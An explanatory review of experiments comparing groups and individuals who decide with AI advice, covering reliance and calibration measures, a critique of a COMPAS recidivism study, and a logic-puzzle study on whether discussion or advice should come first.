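# Small groups and individuals making decisions with AI advice

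## What the experiments compare and how they measure it

AI advice is a recommendation from an algorithm or language model that people may accept or reject when they make a decision. For example, a doctor may read a program's diagnosis before making their own, and a loan officer may look at a credit score. Most experiments on AI advice study people deciding alone. But juries and admissions committees decide together, and a few researchers have begun to compare groups with individuals who receive the same advice.

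*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compares individuals with groups of three in predicting whether criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, will reoffend within two years. Every participant reads a profile of the defendant, which lists age, sex, race, earlier offences as an adult and as a juvenile, and the present charge and its degree. Next to the profile is a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Individuals then pick "will reoffend" or "will not reoffend" on their own. Groups discuss the case in a chatroom and cannot go on to the next defendant until all three members have picked the same answer.

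### The basic design

Nearly every experiment in the field has four parts: a case, a piece of advice, a final decision, and a true outcome that researchers use to check both the advice and the decision. The Broward County data record which defendants reoffended. In other experiments, the true outcome comes from how the material was produced. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) asked people whether a film review was positive or negative, and used the reviewer's own star rating as the answer.

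Because researchers pick the cases, they decide how often the advice is wrong. The model that Lu and colleagues used was right on 15 of their 20 reviews, close to its usual performance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used a model that could tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones 86% of the time, but they chose 16 reviews per person so that half of its answers were wrong. This helps because someone who sees only one or two wrong recommendations reveals little about how they handle wrong recommendations in general. However, the accuracy figures from such an experiment do not apply to a workplace where the same model is wrong one time in seven.

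The timing of the advice also varies. It may appear together with the case, as it did for the defendants, or only after the participant has given a first answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found the second, two-step procedure in 20 of them (a few used both). Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, analysed the one-step version. They point out that in many real decisions nobody judges the case independently before the advice arrives, and that people may cling to a first guess.

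Researchers who study groups must also choose a decision rule, meaning the way members' opinions become one group answer. Chiang and colleagues required consensus because a majority vote would let two members overrule the third. Some experiments don't require a common answer and let people revise their own after talking. How members communicate also matters. Chiang and colleagues used text chat between strangers who appeared to each other as animal avatars, and they caution against applying their results to groups whose members know one another or meet in person. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) had teams of four students meet in university rooms to solve logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot. Each student had a minute to answer privately and rate their confidence before the team talked.

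### Reliance, accuracy and calibration

Reliance is the share of cases in which the final human decision matches the AI advice. This measure counts matches with correct and wrong advice alike, so researchers split the cases by whether the advice was correct. Over-reliance is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the final decision follows it, and under-reliance is the share of cases with correct advice in which the final decision departs from it. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

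In a task with two options, appropriate reliance is the same thing as accuracy, as Lu and colleagues note, because anyone who rejects a wrong answer lands on the right one. Write *a* for the share of cases in which the advice is correct, *u* for under-reliance and *o* for over-reliance. Then:

accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

The first term counts correct advice that people followed, and the second counts wrong advice that they rejected. (With four options, as in the logic puzzles, the second term is too generous, since a team can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one.)

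Some invented numbers show what follows from the formula. Suppose there are 100 cases and the advice is correct in 60 of them.

| | Correct advice followed (of 60) | Wrong advice followed (of 40) | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 36 | 16 | 52% | 60% |
| Group A | 48 | 24 | 72% | 64% |
| Group B | 36 | 36 | 72% | 40% |

Both groups follow the advice in 20 more cases than the individual does, so a measure of reliance alone would not distinguish them. In Group A, 12 of those 20 recommendations are correct and 8 are wrong, so the group makes four more correct decisions than the individual. In Group B, all 20 are wrong, so it makes 20 fewer.

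Accuracy changes by *a* times the fall in under-reliance, minus (1 − *a*) times the rise in over-reliance. If a group follows all advice more often, whether right or wrong, so that under-reliance falls and over-reliance rises by the same amount *d*, accuracy changes by (2*a* − 1)*d*. This is a gain whenever the advice is right more than half the time, even if nobody judges which advice to follow. For the hotel reviews, *a* was exactly one half, so following more advice indiscriminately could not change accuracy.

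Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how much accuracy can vary at a given level of reliance on AI advice. If seven of an AI's ten recommendations are correct and a person follows seven of the ten, the person's accuracy can range from 40% to 100%. It is 100% if the three recommendations the person overrides are the three wrong ones. It is 40% if all three were correct, because the person then follows only four correct recommendations. They also prove that people who cannot tell correct advice from wrong will, on average, never do better than the AI alone, however often they follow it.

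Researchers agree more on the calculations than on the terms. Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" when a person follows advice more often than the advice is correct overall. Schemmer and colleagues use it only when someone had the right answer and gave it up for a wrong recommendation. Natali and colleagues call this second pattern "automation bias", a term that in wider use also covers people who never form a judgment because an automated aid has supplied one. Figures for "over-reliance" from different papers can therefore measure different things, so it helps to check their denominators before comparing them.

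Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If they are perfectly calibrated, answers they give with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Most of the experiments use a coarser measure. Chiang and colleagues asked for confidence from 1 to 5 after each decision, Lu and colleagues from 1 to 7, and both then looked separately at correct and incorrect decisions. Higher confidence in correct decisions and lower confidence in incorrect ones indicate better calibration. Researchers can use these ratings to compare calibration between conditions, but not to tell whether either condition is well calibrated, because a score of 4 out of 5 is not a probability. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), participants estimated how many of their answers were correct, and the researchers subtracted the true number. Someone who guesses 12 and has 9 right overestimates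 by three. In groups, members discuss the decision and then rate their confidence in it separately, so one decision produces three confidence scores.

### Agreement without influence

All the reliance measures so far count matches between the advice and the final decision, but a match can occur without any influence because people often reach the same answer on their own. If a person is right 80% of the time, the advice is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two will agree in 68% of two-option cases (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong) even if the person never sees the advice. A group that is right 90% of the time unaided would agree with the same advice in 74% of cases. The group's measured reliance would be six percentage points higher than the individual's only because the group is better at the task.

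Chiang and colleagues ran a pilot study in which people judged the same defendants without seeing the COMPAS prediction. Those people were right 47.5% of the time and matched COMPAS in 42.3% of cases. In the main experiment, individuals who saw the prediction matched it in 60% of cases. The prediction very probably influenced them, though the pilot was a separate study and not a randomly assigned condition of the main experiment. The pilot participants also worked alone, and nobody measured how often groups would have matched COMPAS without seeing its prediction.

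A first private answer gives a more direct view. The researcher then has three facts about each case: whether the first answer was correct, whether the advice was correct, and whether the final answer was correct. That makes eight combinations. In four of them the first answer and the advice already coincide, and as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from those. Schemmer and colleagues therefore set them aside and compute two rates from the remaining cases:

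- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice correct, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person stayed put.

In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants who saw only the advice scored 29.6% on relative AI reliance and 71.9% on relative self-reliance. The researchers took the higher figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But 28.1% abandoned a correct answer when the advice was wrong, almost the same as the 29.6% who switched when the advice was correct. Participants may have mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. Their accuracy fell slightly, from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. Detecting this pattern requires recording first answers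 as well as final ones.

Researchers can also use a person's first answer, made without advice, to calculate the best result obtainable by combining that answer with the advice. They can then compare the person's real decisions with that result. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) bases its definition of reliance on this benchmark.

Lu and colleagues had defensible reasons for not collecting people's answers before showing them the AI's advice. They wanted to study settings where the advice is present from the start. They also argue that the cases Schemmer and colleagues discard are informative, because a person who abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed must distrust the AI a good deal.

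The method is harder to apply to groups, because three or four private answers are not yet a group answer. Natali and colleagues had some teams discuss each puzzle before consulting the chatbot, and used the answer they agreed on as the starting point. The other teams saw the advice before talking, so the researchers combined the members' private answers, weighted by confidence, into a substitute. This substitute may differ from what the members would have decided together. When such a team moves from a wrong answer to a right one, the change may come from the advice or from a teammate who knew better.

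### The four-cell design

To separate the effect of advice from the effect of company, an experiment needs individuals and groups, each with and without AI advice, and random assignment among the four. With invented accuracy figures the result might look like this:

| | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 60% | 70% |
| Groups | 70% | 72% |

Here advice adds ten points for individuals and two for groups, so individuals gain eight points more from it. The right-hand column alone shows only that advised groups score two points higher than advised individuals. That column would be the same if unaided groups scored 55% and advice raised their score by seventeen points, in which case groups would benefit more than individuals.

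Few experiments fill all four cells, partly because groups are hard to recruit: a hundred groups of three require three hundred people, and each group's members must be available at the same time. Chiang and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two cells with advice. They used their pilot as the comparison for unaided individuals and had no unaided groups. They can therefore show whether groups matched the advice more or less often than individuals, but not how much of the difference would have existed without the advice. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 138 three-person groups choosing a job candidate, some with a language model steering the discussion and some without, but includes no individuals. This design can show whether the model helps groups, but not whether one person with all the same information would have gained as much.

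Unaided conditions are useful for the error measures as well, because researchers can score people against advice they never saw. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, defined over-reliance as being wrong on the questions where the AI was wrong, and applied this definition to a control group that saw no AI suggestions. The control group scored above zero, because people make mistakes unaided, but significantly lower than the groups that saw suggestions. Among participants who saw only the AI's label, the raw scores were 66% for tutors and 75.5% for workers recruited online. Part of each score is ordinary human error, so only the difference from the control group can be attributed to the advice.

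Natali and colleagues come closest to covering all four cells, by testing them in sequence. Everyone first answers alone. Some people then consult the chatbot alone, while some teams give one joint answer before seeing the advice and another after. (The other teams saw the advice first and never gave a joint answer without it, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of discussion and AI for these teams.) But people have also had more time to think when they answer the same puzzle again. One remedy is a control group that answers again without discussion or advice. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025), an experiment without AI advice, 60 people answered 42 two-option medical questions. Half then discussed the questions in groups of three, and half answered them again alone. This controls for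 the effect of a second look but not for time spent. Re-answering took a median of 11 minutes and discussion took 51, so some of any gain from discussion could come from the extra forty minutes with the questions.

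## Predicting reoffending: groups and individuals given the same algorithm

Chiang and colleagues randomly assigned people to judge, alone or in a group, whether defendants would reoffend, using the same COMPAS predictions. Groups followed the predictions more often than individuals did, both when COMPAS was right and when it was wrong. The extra correct decisions and extra mistakes almost cancelled out, so groups were only slightly more accurate, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

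### How the experiment ran

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Because the members of a group had to be online at the same time, the researchers first recruited a large pool. In this first phase, 1,444 workers judged eight defendants without AI advice and passed an attention check. A few days later, 326 of them took part in the main experiment, whose plan the researchers had registered in advance.

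Everyone started alone, with nine practice cases (one of them another attention check). For each, they saw a profile and the COMPAS prediction, made their own prediction, and then learned whether the defendant had reoffended. COMPAS was right on five of the eight real practice cases (62.5%), and the average participant was right on 63.1%. A summary page then showed people their results next to the algorithm's, so they started the main part knowing that COMPAS was often wrong and no better than they were.

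Participants then judged six formal cases, this time without feedback. Individuals continued alone, while the others waited in an online lobby for two partners and then had to agree on each case by chat. Each participant received a base payment of one dollar plus 40 cents for each correct final prediction. The six cases came from a pool of 30, and every set had three Black and three White defendants, with equal reoffending rates. Two of the six were "twins", who had the same outcome and whose profiles differed only in race.

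Participants saw a simplified version of COMPAS's output. The program uses answers to 137 questions to score defendants from 1 to 10, and labels scores from 5 to 7 "medium" risk, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. Chiang and colleagues turned any score of 5 or more into "will reoffend", so participants who wanted to overrule the algorithm only on borderline cases could not tell which those were.

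The final sample had 93 individuals and 92 groups. Only 49 of the groups still had three members at the end. The other 43 were pairs, because a member had dropped out or the system had removed someone who did nothing for two minutes.

### Reliance and accuracy

| | Individuals | Groups | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 60% | 73% | below 0.001 |
| Under-reliance | 37% | 24% | 0.009 |
| Over-reliance | 53% | 68% | 0.010 |
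| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% | 0.452 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if groups and individuals did not really differ. The researchers adjusted the two middle values because they were making two comparisons.)

Groups followed correct advice in 76% of cases, compared with 63% for individuals, so their under-reliance was 13 points lower. They also followed wrong advice more often, in 68% of cases compared with 53%, so their over-reliance was 15 points higher. Neither individuals nor groups could tell correct advice from wrong advice very well. Individuals followed correct advice only ten points more often than wrong advice, and groups only eight. Discussion made people more willing to follow COMPAS but apparently no better at spotting its errors.

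The experiment was too small to measure the difference in accuracy precisely. Groups scored 2.5 percentage points higher than individuals, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported test statistic, of roughly 4 points worse to 9 points better. The result rules out a very large advantage for groups on these cases, but not one of 9 points, which would matter a good deal in a courtroom. COMPAS was right on 17 of the 30 defendants in the pool (56.7%), so a participant who copied all its predictions could expect to do about as well as either the groups or the individuals.

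The kind of error matters too. The reported error rates imply that 12 of the 30 defendants reoffended and that COMPAS wrongly predicted that eight of them would not. It also wrongly predicted that five of the other 18 would reoffend. Most of the wrong advice was therefore false reassurance, and a group that accepted it was usually predicting that a future reoffender would not reoffend. In other tasks, wrong advice may mostly be false alarms, which people may find easier or harder to reject.

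### How good the advice must be for groups to gain

The accuracy formula for two-option tasks shows why the large difference in reliance had little effect on accuracy. COMPAS was correct in 56.7% of the cases in the pool. Groups rejected correct advice 13 percentage points less often than individuals did, which raises accuracy by 0.567 × 13, or 7.4 points. In the other 43.3% of cases, where COMPAS was wrong, groups accepted the advice 15 points more often, which lowers accuracy by 0.433 × 15, or 6.5 points, leaving a net gain of 0.9 points.

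The measured difference was somewhat larger, at 2.5 points. The two can differ because each person or group saw only six of the 30 cases, and some got more wrong predictions than others.

The same calculation gives a break-even point. If *a* is the share of advice that is correct, groups and individuals are equally accurate when

13*a* = 15(1 − *a*)

which gives *a* = 15/28, or about 54%. Above that, the groups' greater willingness to follow advice helps them, and below it they do worse than individuals. COMPAS was only just above the line on these cases.

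*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) puts the accuracy of COMPAS at 65% on a larger set of 1,000 defendants from the same county. If the reliance rates stayed the same, groups given advice of that accuracy would lead individuals by about 3 points. They would lead by about 7 points if the advice were right 80% of the time, and trail by about 4 if it were right 40% of the time.

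These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, partly because the estimates behind them are imprecise. The test statistics imply that the true fall in under-reliance could be from about 4 to 22 points, and the true rise in over-reliance from about 5 to 25. The break-even point would be 36% if under-reliance fell by 18 points and over-reliance rose by 10, but 69% if under-reliance fell by 9 and over-reliance rose by 20.

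The rates would probably also change with a better AI, because people notice how often an adviser fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. Participants worked alone and on a very different task, so the experiment supports little more than the general direction of the effect. It does not show whether groups would react more strongly than individuals to a better adviser. The difference between them might even shrink, because if individuals already accept nearly all of an adviser's recommendations, groups cannot accept many more.

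It is also unclear whether a newer system would give better advice on these cases. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) tested language models on COMPAS data and found that the models on their own predicted reoffending no better than humans or COMPAS did. Language models have improved greatly since then, but a short profile of age, charge and criminal record limits how well any adviser can predict reoffending. The tested models' decisions were also much closer to human decisions than to those of COMPAS. People might therefore often agree with such a model without having seen its advice, in which case counting how often their decisions match the advice would overstate its effect.

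### Confidence, fairness and credit

The researchers compared the confidence of group members and individuals in four situations, defined by whether people had followed the advice and whether the decision was correct. Confidence differed reliably only when people had correctly overturned the advice, with group members averaging 4.09 out of 5 and individuals 3.81 (adjusted p = 0.047).

Individuals were much less confident when they departed from COMPAS, while group members showed no such drop. Chiang and colleagues take this as a sign that groups may be better calibrated when they reject advice. The evidence is thin because the adjusted p-value is just under the usual 0.05 cut-off. Better calibration would also require groups to be less sure when they reject good advice, and there was no reliable difference then.

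Groups also overturned wrong advice less often than individuals did, in 32% of cases compared with 47%, and could do so only if every member agreed. When a member objected hesitantly, the group may have ended up following COMPAS. The remaining objections would then be the ones people felt sure about, so average confidence would be higher even if discussion had made nobody more confident about any particular case.

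Groups did not understand the algorithm noticeably better than individuals. At the end, participants rated how strongly each of the eight items in the profile influenced COMPAS, and the researchers correlated these ratings with how closely each item was related to its predictions. The average correlation was 0.10 for people in groups and 0.05 for individuals, where 1 would be a perfect match, so participants generally had little idea what drove the predictions.

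Accuracy differed less by race for groups than for individuals. Individuals predicted correctly for 48.4% of Black defendants and about 62% of White defendants, a gap of 14 points. Groups predicted correctly for 56.9% and 58.7%, a gap of 1.8 points. The gap narrowed mostly because groups did better than individuals for Black defendants, but partly because they did nearly 4 points worse for White defendants.

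The plan had three main fairness measures: accuracy, the difference in how often people predicted reoffending for Black and White defendants, and the difference in their predictions for the twins. The last two did not differ reliably between groups and individuals. The p-value for the accuracy gap was 0.028 before correcting for the three tests. A standard correction would multiply it by three, to 0.084, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The result is a good reason to run another experiment, but it is weak evidence for telling courts that groups are fairer.

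Chiang and colleagues also take the fairness result as a hint that groups relied on COMPAS selectively, because they followed it more than individuals did without becoming less fair, even though the algorithm was biased. It wrongly predicted reoffending for 44% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 11% of the White ones. Groups may have been more selective about particular defendants, but they were no more selective than individuals overall, given how often they accepted wrong advice.

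After the last case, participants learned the true outcomes and divided the credit or blame for each decision on a pie chart. Individuals split it between themselves and the AI, while group members had a third slice for their teammates. To make the two comparable, the researchers divided each slice by an equal share (half for individuals, a third for group members). For correct decisions, group members gave the AI 0.96 of an equal share and themselves 1.01, while individuals gave the AI 0.89 and themselves 1.10.

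So groups gave the AI more credit only in this relative sense. In plain percentages, individuals gave it about 45% of the credit, and group members, who divided credit among more parties, gave it about 32%. The p-values are very small, but the test treated more than a thousand ratings as independent even though each person supplied up to six. When the decision was wrong, group members and individuals assigned blame in much the same way, with no sign that group members blamed the algorithm more.

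### What group members wrote to each other

In the chat logs, many conversations began with COMPAS's prediction, which may help explain why the algorithm had more influence in groups. "I agree with the machine prediction," one person wrote as the group's first message. Another opened by saying that the defendant had one prior offence and "could go either way", and then reported the machine's answer. In conversations like these, someone brought up the advice before anyone had offered an independent view, and the rest of the discussion could easily become about whether the advice was reasonable.

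Other people formed a view from the profile and cited the prediction in support. One argued that a woman would not reoffend because she had stayed out of trouble for 42 years, and added, "Also the machine agrees." Someone deciding alone can reason the same way, but in a group the prediction can also help persuade other members, and anyone who disagrees has to answer both the argument and the prediction.

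Groups also used COMPAS to settle disagreements. In one group, a member leaned towards "will reoffend" because the defendant had stolen a car, and a second member disagreed. A third said, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first replied, "I'm not sure. I'll go with what you guys think." The group needed a common answer before it could move on, and it accepted the COMPAS prediction as a neutral one, although nobody had found a new reason to believe it.

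This use of the advice has no real counterpart among individuals, because they can always pick an answer even if they hesitate. It was also likely to come up often. For 80% of the cases in the pilot study, which had no AI advice, at least a fifth of people disagreed with the majority. A pair that disagrees has no majority, and nearly half of the groups were pairs by the end.

In discussion, members sometimes gave reasons to doubt the advice. The group that began with "could go either way" rejected the prediction after one member pointed out that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first was a juvenile one, and the others quickly agreed. The same member had agreed with the model's prediction about a different defendant. In another group, someone recalled that the machine "was wrong on many cases in the learning part" (the practice cases). Some groups never mentioned COMPAS.

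Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups tend to settle on the AI's answer when members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and tend to reject it when one member feels strongly that it is wrong. This is plausible and would fit both the higher reliance and the confident rejections, but the experiment did not test it, because nobody recorded how sure each member was before the discussion.

The paper gives examples of each use of the advice but does not count them. The difference in reliance between groups and individuals comes to about 70 of the groups' 552 decisions. If groups used COMPAS to break a tie in 60 of those, tie-breaking would explain most of the difference, but if they did so in only ten, we would need another explanation.

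Everyone saw the COMPAS prediction next to the profile, but groups also saw it in their chatroom, as an opening message from a "risk analysis bot", and some members then posted it again themselves. Groups may have relied more on the advice partly because they saw it repeatedly. If so, a different chatroom design might have produced a smaller difference between groups and individuals. Rerunning the group condition without the bot's message would be an easy way to check.

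### Weak points in the comparison

The most serious gap is that the study had no groups without AI advice, and such groups might have matched COMPAS more often than individuals anyway. In a well-known earlier experiment, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked laypeople to judge Broward County defendants without seeing COMPAS, then pooled the answers. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the pooled answers were right 67% of the time and matched COMPAS for 69.2% of defendants, close to the 73% that Chiang and colleagues found in groups that did see the predictions.

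But Chiang and colleagues chose different cases, on which unaided individuals matched COMPAS only 42.3% of the time. If three such people judged independently and took a majority vote, and each had a 42.3% chance of matching COMPAS on every case, the majority would match it in about 39% of cases, so pooling alone would lower agreement. Real cases vary and real groups talk, so this calculation is not conclusive, but it makes it less likely that a reliance of 73% is mostly coincidence. It is still impossible to say whether the advice improved the groups' accuracy, because nobody knows how accurate they would have been without it.

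Random assignment was also imperfect. If someone assigned to a group waited in the lobby for more than five minutes, the system moved them to the individual condition. This happened to 22 people, almost a quarter of the final 93 individuals. They may have taken part at quieter times of day or been annoyed by the wait, but they cannot plausibly account for the main result. For the other 71 individuals to have matched COMPAS as often as the groups did, the 22 would have had to match it in only about 18% of cases, far below even the rate for people who never saw its predictions.

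The dropouts are harder to dismiss. The 92 groups began with 276 members and ended with 233, so about one in six left or was removed. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more willing to compromise. The researchers found no significant difference between the two conditions in accuracy or reliance on the practice cases. This is reassuring about how people behaved alone, but the check doesn't show how the departures changed the groups. The main comparisons also combine pairs with groups of three, though disagreement is a different problem in a pair.

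Group size also complicates an exploratory result on diversity. In the first phase, participants had judged eight defendants who differed almost only in race and in whether the charge was a felony or a less serious misdemeanour. The researchers used these answers to work out how each person's predictions shifted with race and with the charge, and called a group diverse if even its two most similar members had opposing patterns. The 13 diverse groups matched COMPAS in 60% of cases, the same as individuals, while the other 79 groups matched it in 75% (p = 0.033). The diverse groups were no more accurate than the others.

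A pair meets this definition if its two members oppose each other, but a group of three meets it only if every member opposes both of the others. If people's patterns pointed in random directions, half of all pairs would qualify, but only one in 16 groups of three would. The 13 diverse groups may therefore have been mostly pairs, and their size may partly explain their lower reliance. On the twin cases, diverse groups tended to predict reoffending for the White twin and not the Black one, but the average reflects a net difference of three groups out of 13. Chiang and colleagues warn against reading too much into these results.

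Groups and individuals also differ in how long they spend on each case. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), online participants working alone spent less than ten seconds on most cases. People who have to agree by chat are very unlikely to be that quick. Some of the apparent effect of working in a group could come from spending longer on each defendant. An individual condition with a minimum time per case would help separate the two effects.

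The participants were also anonymous strangers who met once and had little at stake. People with relevant training may do better. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) gave the same prediction task to online workers and to a second set of participants that included criminology students, data scientists and staff who use a risk tool in Catalonia's justice system. The second set predicted more accurately, and both sets improved when they saw the algorithm's assessment.

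*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews a field trial in which judges followed the recommendations of a US pretrial risk tool about 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not use it. The review finds that judges often override algorithms, and it finds no clear evidence that they over-rely on them. This evidence covers judges deciding alone, so it does not show whether a panel would follow advice more than a single judge would. It does suggest caution about applying the 68% over-reliance found in online groups to courts.

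The cases were unusually hard. People in the pilot were right only 47.5% of the time, whereas Lin and colleagues found 62% accuracy among online participants who judged a much larger set of Broward County defendants without feedback. People who find a task this hard have good reason to rely on an algorithm, perhaps especially when they must also agree with one another. On an easier task, a group might include someone who knows the answer and can show the others why the advice is wrong.

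COMPAS's predictions were weak, though that is fairly normal for this kind of task. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose scores for ranking defendants by risk ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The proportion of defendants who are rearrested matters more. About half of those in the main Broward County data were rearrested, and the experiment kept a similar proportion. Violent rearrest is much rarer, at 11%. Lin and colleagues found that participants predicting it without feedback were right only 60% of the time, against 89% for COMPAS, because they expected far too much violence. Following the algorithm more often would make these predictions much more accurate, but predicting that nobody would be rearrested for violence would work just as well.

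Even the "true outcome" is uncertain. As *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) points out, the data record whether police arrested a defendant again, not whether the defendant committed another crime. The same behaviour leads to more arrests in neighbourhoods that police patrol more heavily. This matters most for the racial accuracy gap, since a prediction that counts as wrong for one defendant might have counted as right under different policing. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that a processing mistake left too many reoffenders in the widely used two-year data that the news organisation ProPublica compiled. The mistake inflates the overall rate of reoffending, but it should matter less here because the researchers balanced the outcomes when they chose their cases.

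Finally, participants never gave a private answer to a formal case before they saw the COMPAS prediction, so we can't tell whether a group that matched a wrong prediction had given up a right answer. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment in which the same team collected private predictions first, but that experiment had no individual condition to compare with the groups.

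## Whether private judgment, AI advice or discussion comes first

The groups in the reoffending experiment saw the COMPAS prediction with the case, so every member knew the algorithm's answer before anyone typed anything. Other researchers first collect a private answer from each member, or withhold the advice until the group has talked. The order could matter because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer a person considers. In a group, that answer may come from the AI, a member's own attempt, or whoever speaks first.

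### What each order protects and risks

| Order | What it protects | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice, discussion | Time to examine the advice together | Members anchor on the AI before forming a view |
| Private answer, AI advice, discussion | Each member's own first judgment | Members drop a correct answer before anyone hears it |
| Private answer, discussion, AI advice | A group view formed without the AI | The first speaker sways the others, or the group settles and dismisses good advice |

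Take a puzzle whose correct answer is B. Working alone, Anna and Ben would choose B and Carla would choose C. The AI recommends C.

If the recommendation comes first, Anna and Ben see C before they have worked anything out. They may look for reasons C could be right and never find B. But the group can spend its whole discussion on the recommendation, which helps when the AI is usually right.

If everyone writes down an answer before seeing the recommendation, Anna and Ben will notice that the AI disagrees with them. They may still switch to C without saying so, and the group will then hear three people in favour of C and have nothing to discuss. Reading out the original answers would prevent this. However, people may defend a written answer simply because they have committed to it.

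If the group talks before it sees the AI's recommendation, Anna and Ben can argue for B without the AI counting against them, and the group already has reasons to reject C when the AI recommends it. But Carla may speak first and sound so sure of herself that the others follow her. If three people would each be right 60% of the time and judge independently, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time. If two of them always copy the first speaker, the group is right only 60% of the time. The group may also settle on a wrong answer and be so confident in it that it dismisses a correct recommendation.

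### Logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot

Natali and colleagues compared the last two of these orders with each other and with individuals who used the same AI. Master's students worked on 19 puzzles, ranging from number patterns to anagrams. The "chatbot" was a mock-up with scripted answers and explanations, and it was right on 13 puzzles (68.4%). The researchers made its first nine answers correct to build trust. The six wrong answers came at puzzles 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 19.

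Everyone had three minutes per puzzle and spent the first minute answering alone. After that the procedures differed:

- Individuals saw the chatbot's answer and had two minutes to give a final one.
- AI-first teams saw the chatbot's answer and then had two minutes to discuss it and agree.
- Group-first teams talked for a minute and gave a joint answer, then saw the chatbot's answer and had another minute to agree on a final one.

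Even in the "AI-first" teams, people answered privately before seeing the AI's advice, so the experiment does not test what happens when advice arrives before anyone has formed a view, as it did with COMPAS.

| | Pooled private answers | After discussion, before advice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | | | 69.1% |
| AI-first teams | 57.9% | | 78.9% |
| Group-first teams | 50.0% | 57.9% | 75.0% |

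(The 57.9% for group-first teams after discussion follows from the error counts below.)

Both kinds of team scored higher than the individuals, who did about as well as the chatbot alone. The teams combined were right on 76.7% of puzzles. Their lead over individuals could be due to chance (p is about 0.09 in a simple test that treats every answer as independent). Neither kind of team reliably beat the chatbot (p = 0.109 for AI-first teams and 0.300 for group-first teams).

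The difference between the two orders is smaller still. AI-first teams averaged 4 final errors in 19 puzzles and group-first teams averaged 4.75. Even if every answer is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 10 points in favour of group-first teams to 18 points in favour of AI-first teams. The AI-first teams were also 8 points ahead on their private answers, before the procedures diverged, and they improved less from there, by 21 points compared with 25 for the group-first teams.

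### Whether discussion or advice removed more errors

Natali and colleagues conclude that talking with peers is still "the most powerful booster of human performance". The group-first teams provide a test of this, because they gave one joint answer before the advice and one after it. Their pooled private answers contained 38 errors. Their joint answers contained 32 errors after discussion and 19 after they saw the chatbot's answers.

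Discussion removed 6 errors, and the final step removed 13. But the final step also included another minute of talk, so some of those 13 corrections might have happened without the chatbot. If the extra talk produced at least 4 of them, discussion did at least as much as the advice. That is possible, but nobody measured how many corrections came from the extra talk.

A second point favours discussion. The starting figure of 38 already pools the members' answers, which gives a group some of the benefit of having several people. A comparison with the average member working alone might show a larger gain, but part of that gain would come from pooling answers, which requires no conversation.

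The paper's summary also ranks collective intelligence above individuals with AI support. In the experiment, however, individuals with the chatbot were right on 69.1% of puzzles, while the four-person group-first teams were right on 57.9% before they saw any advice. The teams that beat the individuals also had the chatbot. These figures are consistent with discussion helping on top of AI advice, but they do not support the claim that discussion helps more than advice does.

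### Automation bias and the measurement problem

Natali and colleagues found less automation bias (giving up a correct answer for wrong advice) in teams than in individuals, and less in teams that held a discussion before seeing the AI's advice than in teams that saw the advice first. However, the teams that began with discussion were more likely to keep a wrong answer when the advice was correct. The researchers suspect that early discussion can entrench a view and lead teams to give the AI's advice little weight.

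This fits the worry about settled groups, but the researchers used different starting points to measure the teams. They used a joint answer for group-first teams and pooled private answers for AI-first teams, and this difference alone could produce the pattern.

Suppose a team's pooled answers are right, but a persuasive member then talks the team into a mistake on a puzzle where the chatbot is also wrong. In an AI-first team, the mistake counts as automation bias even if everyone ignored the chatbot. In a group-first team, it does not count because it happens before the starting answer is recorded.

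The other measure has the same problem in reverse. A group-first team has already corrected its easier errors before it sees the advice, and the remaining ones are probably harder to correct. When an AI-first team corrects either kind, the correction counts as accepting good advice. Both differences could therefore appear even if the order had no effect on how people treated the chatbot.

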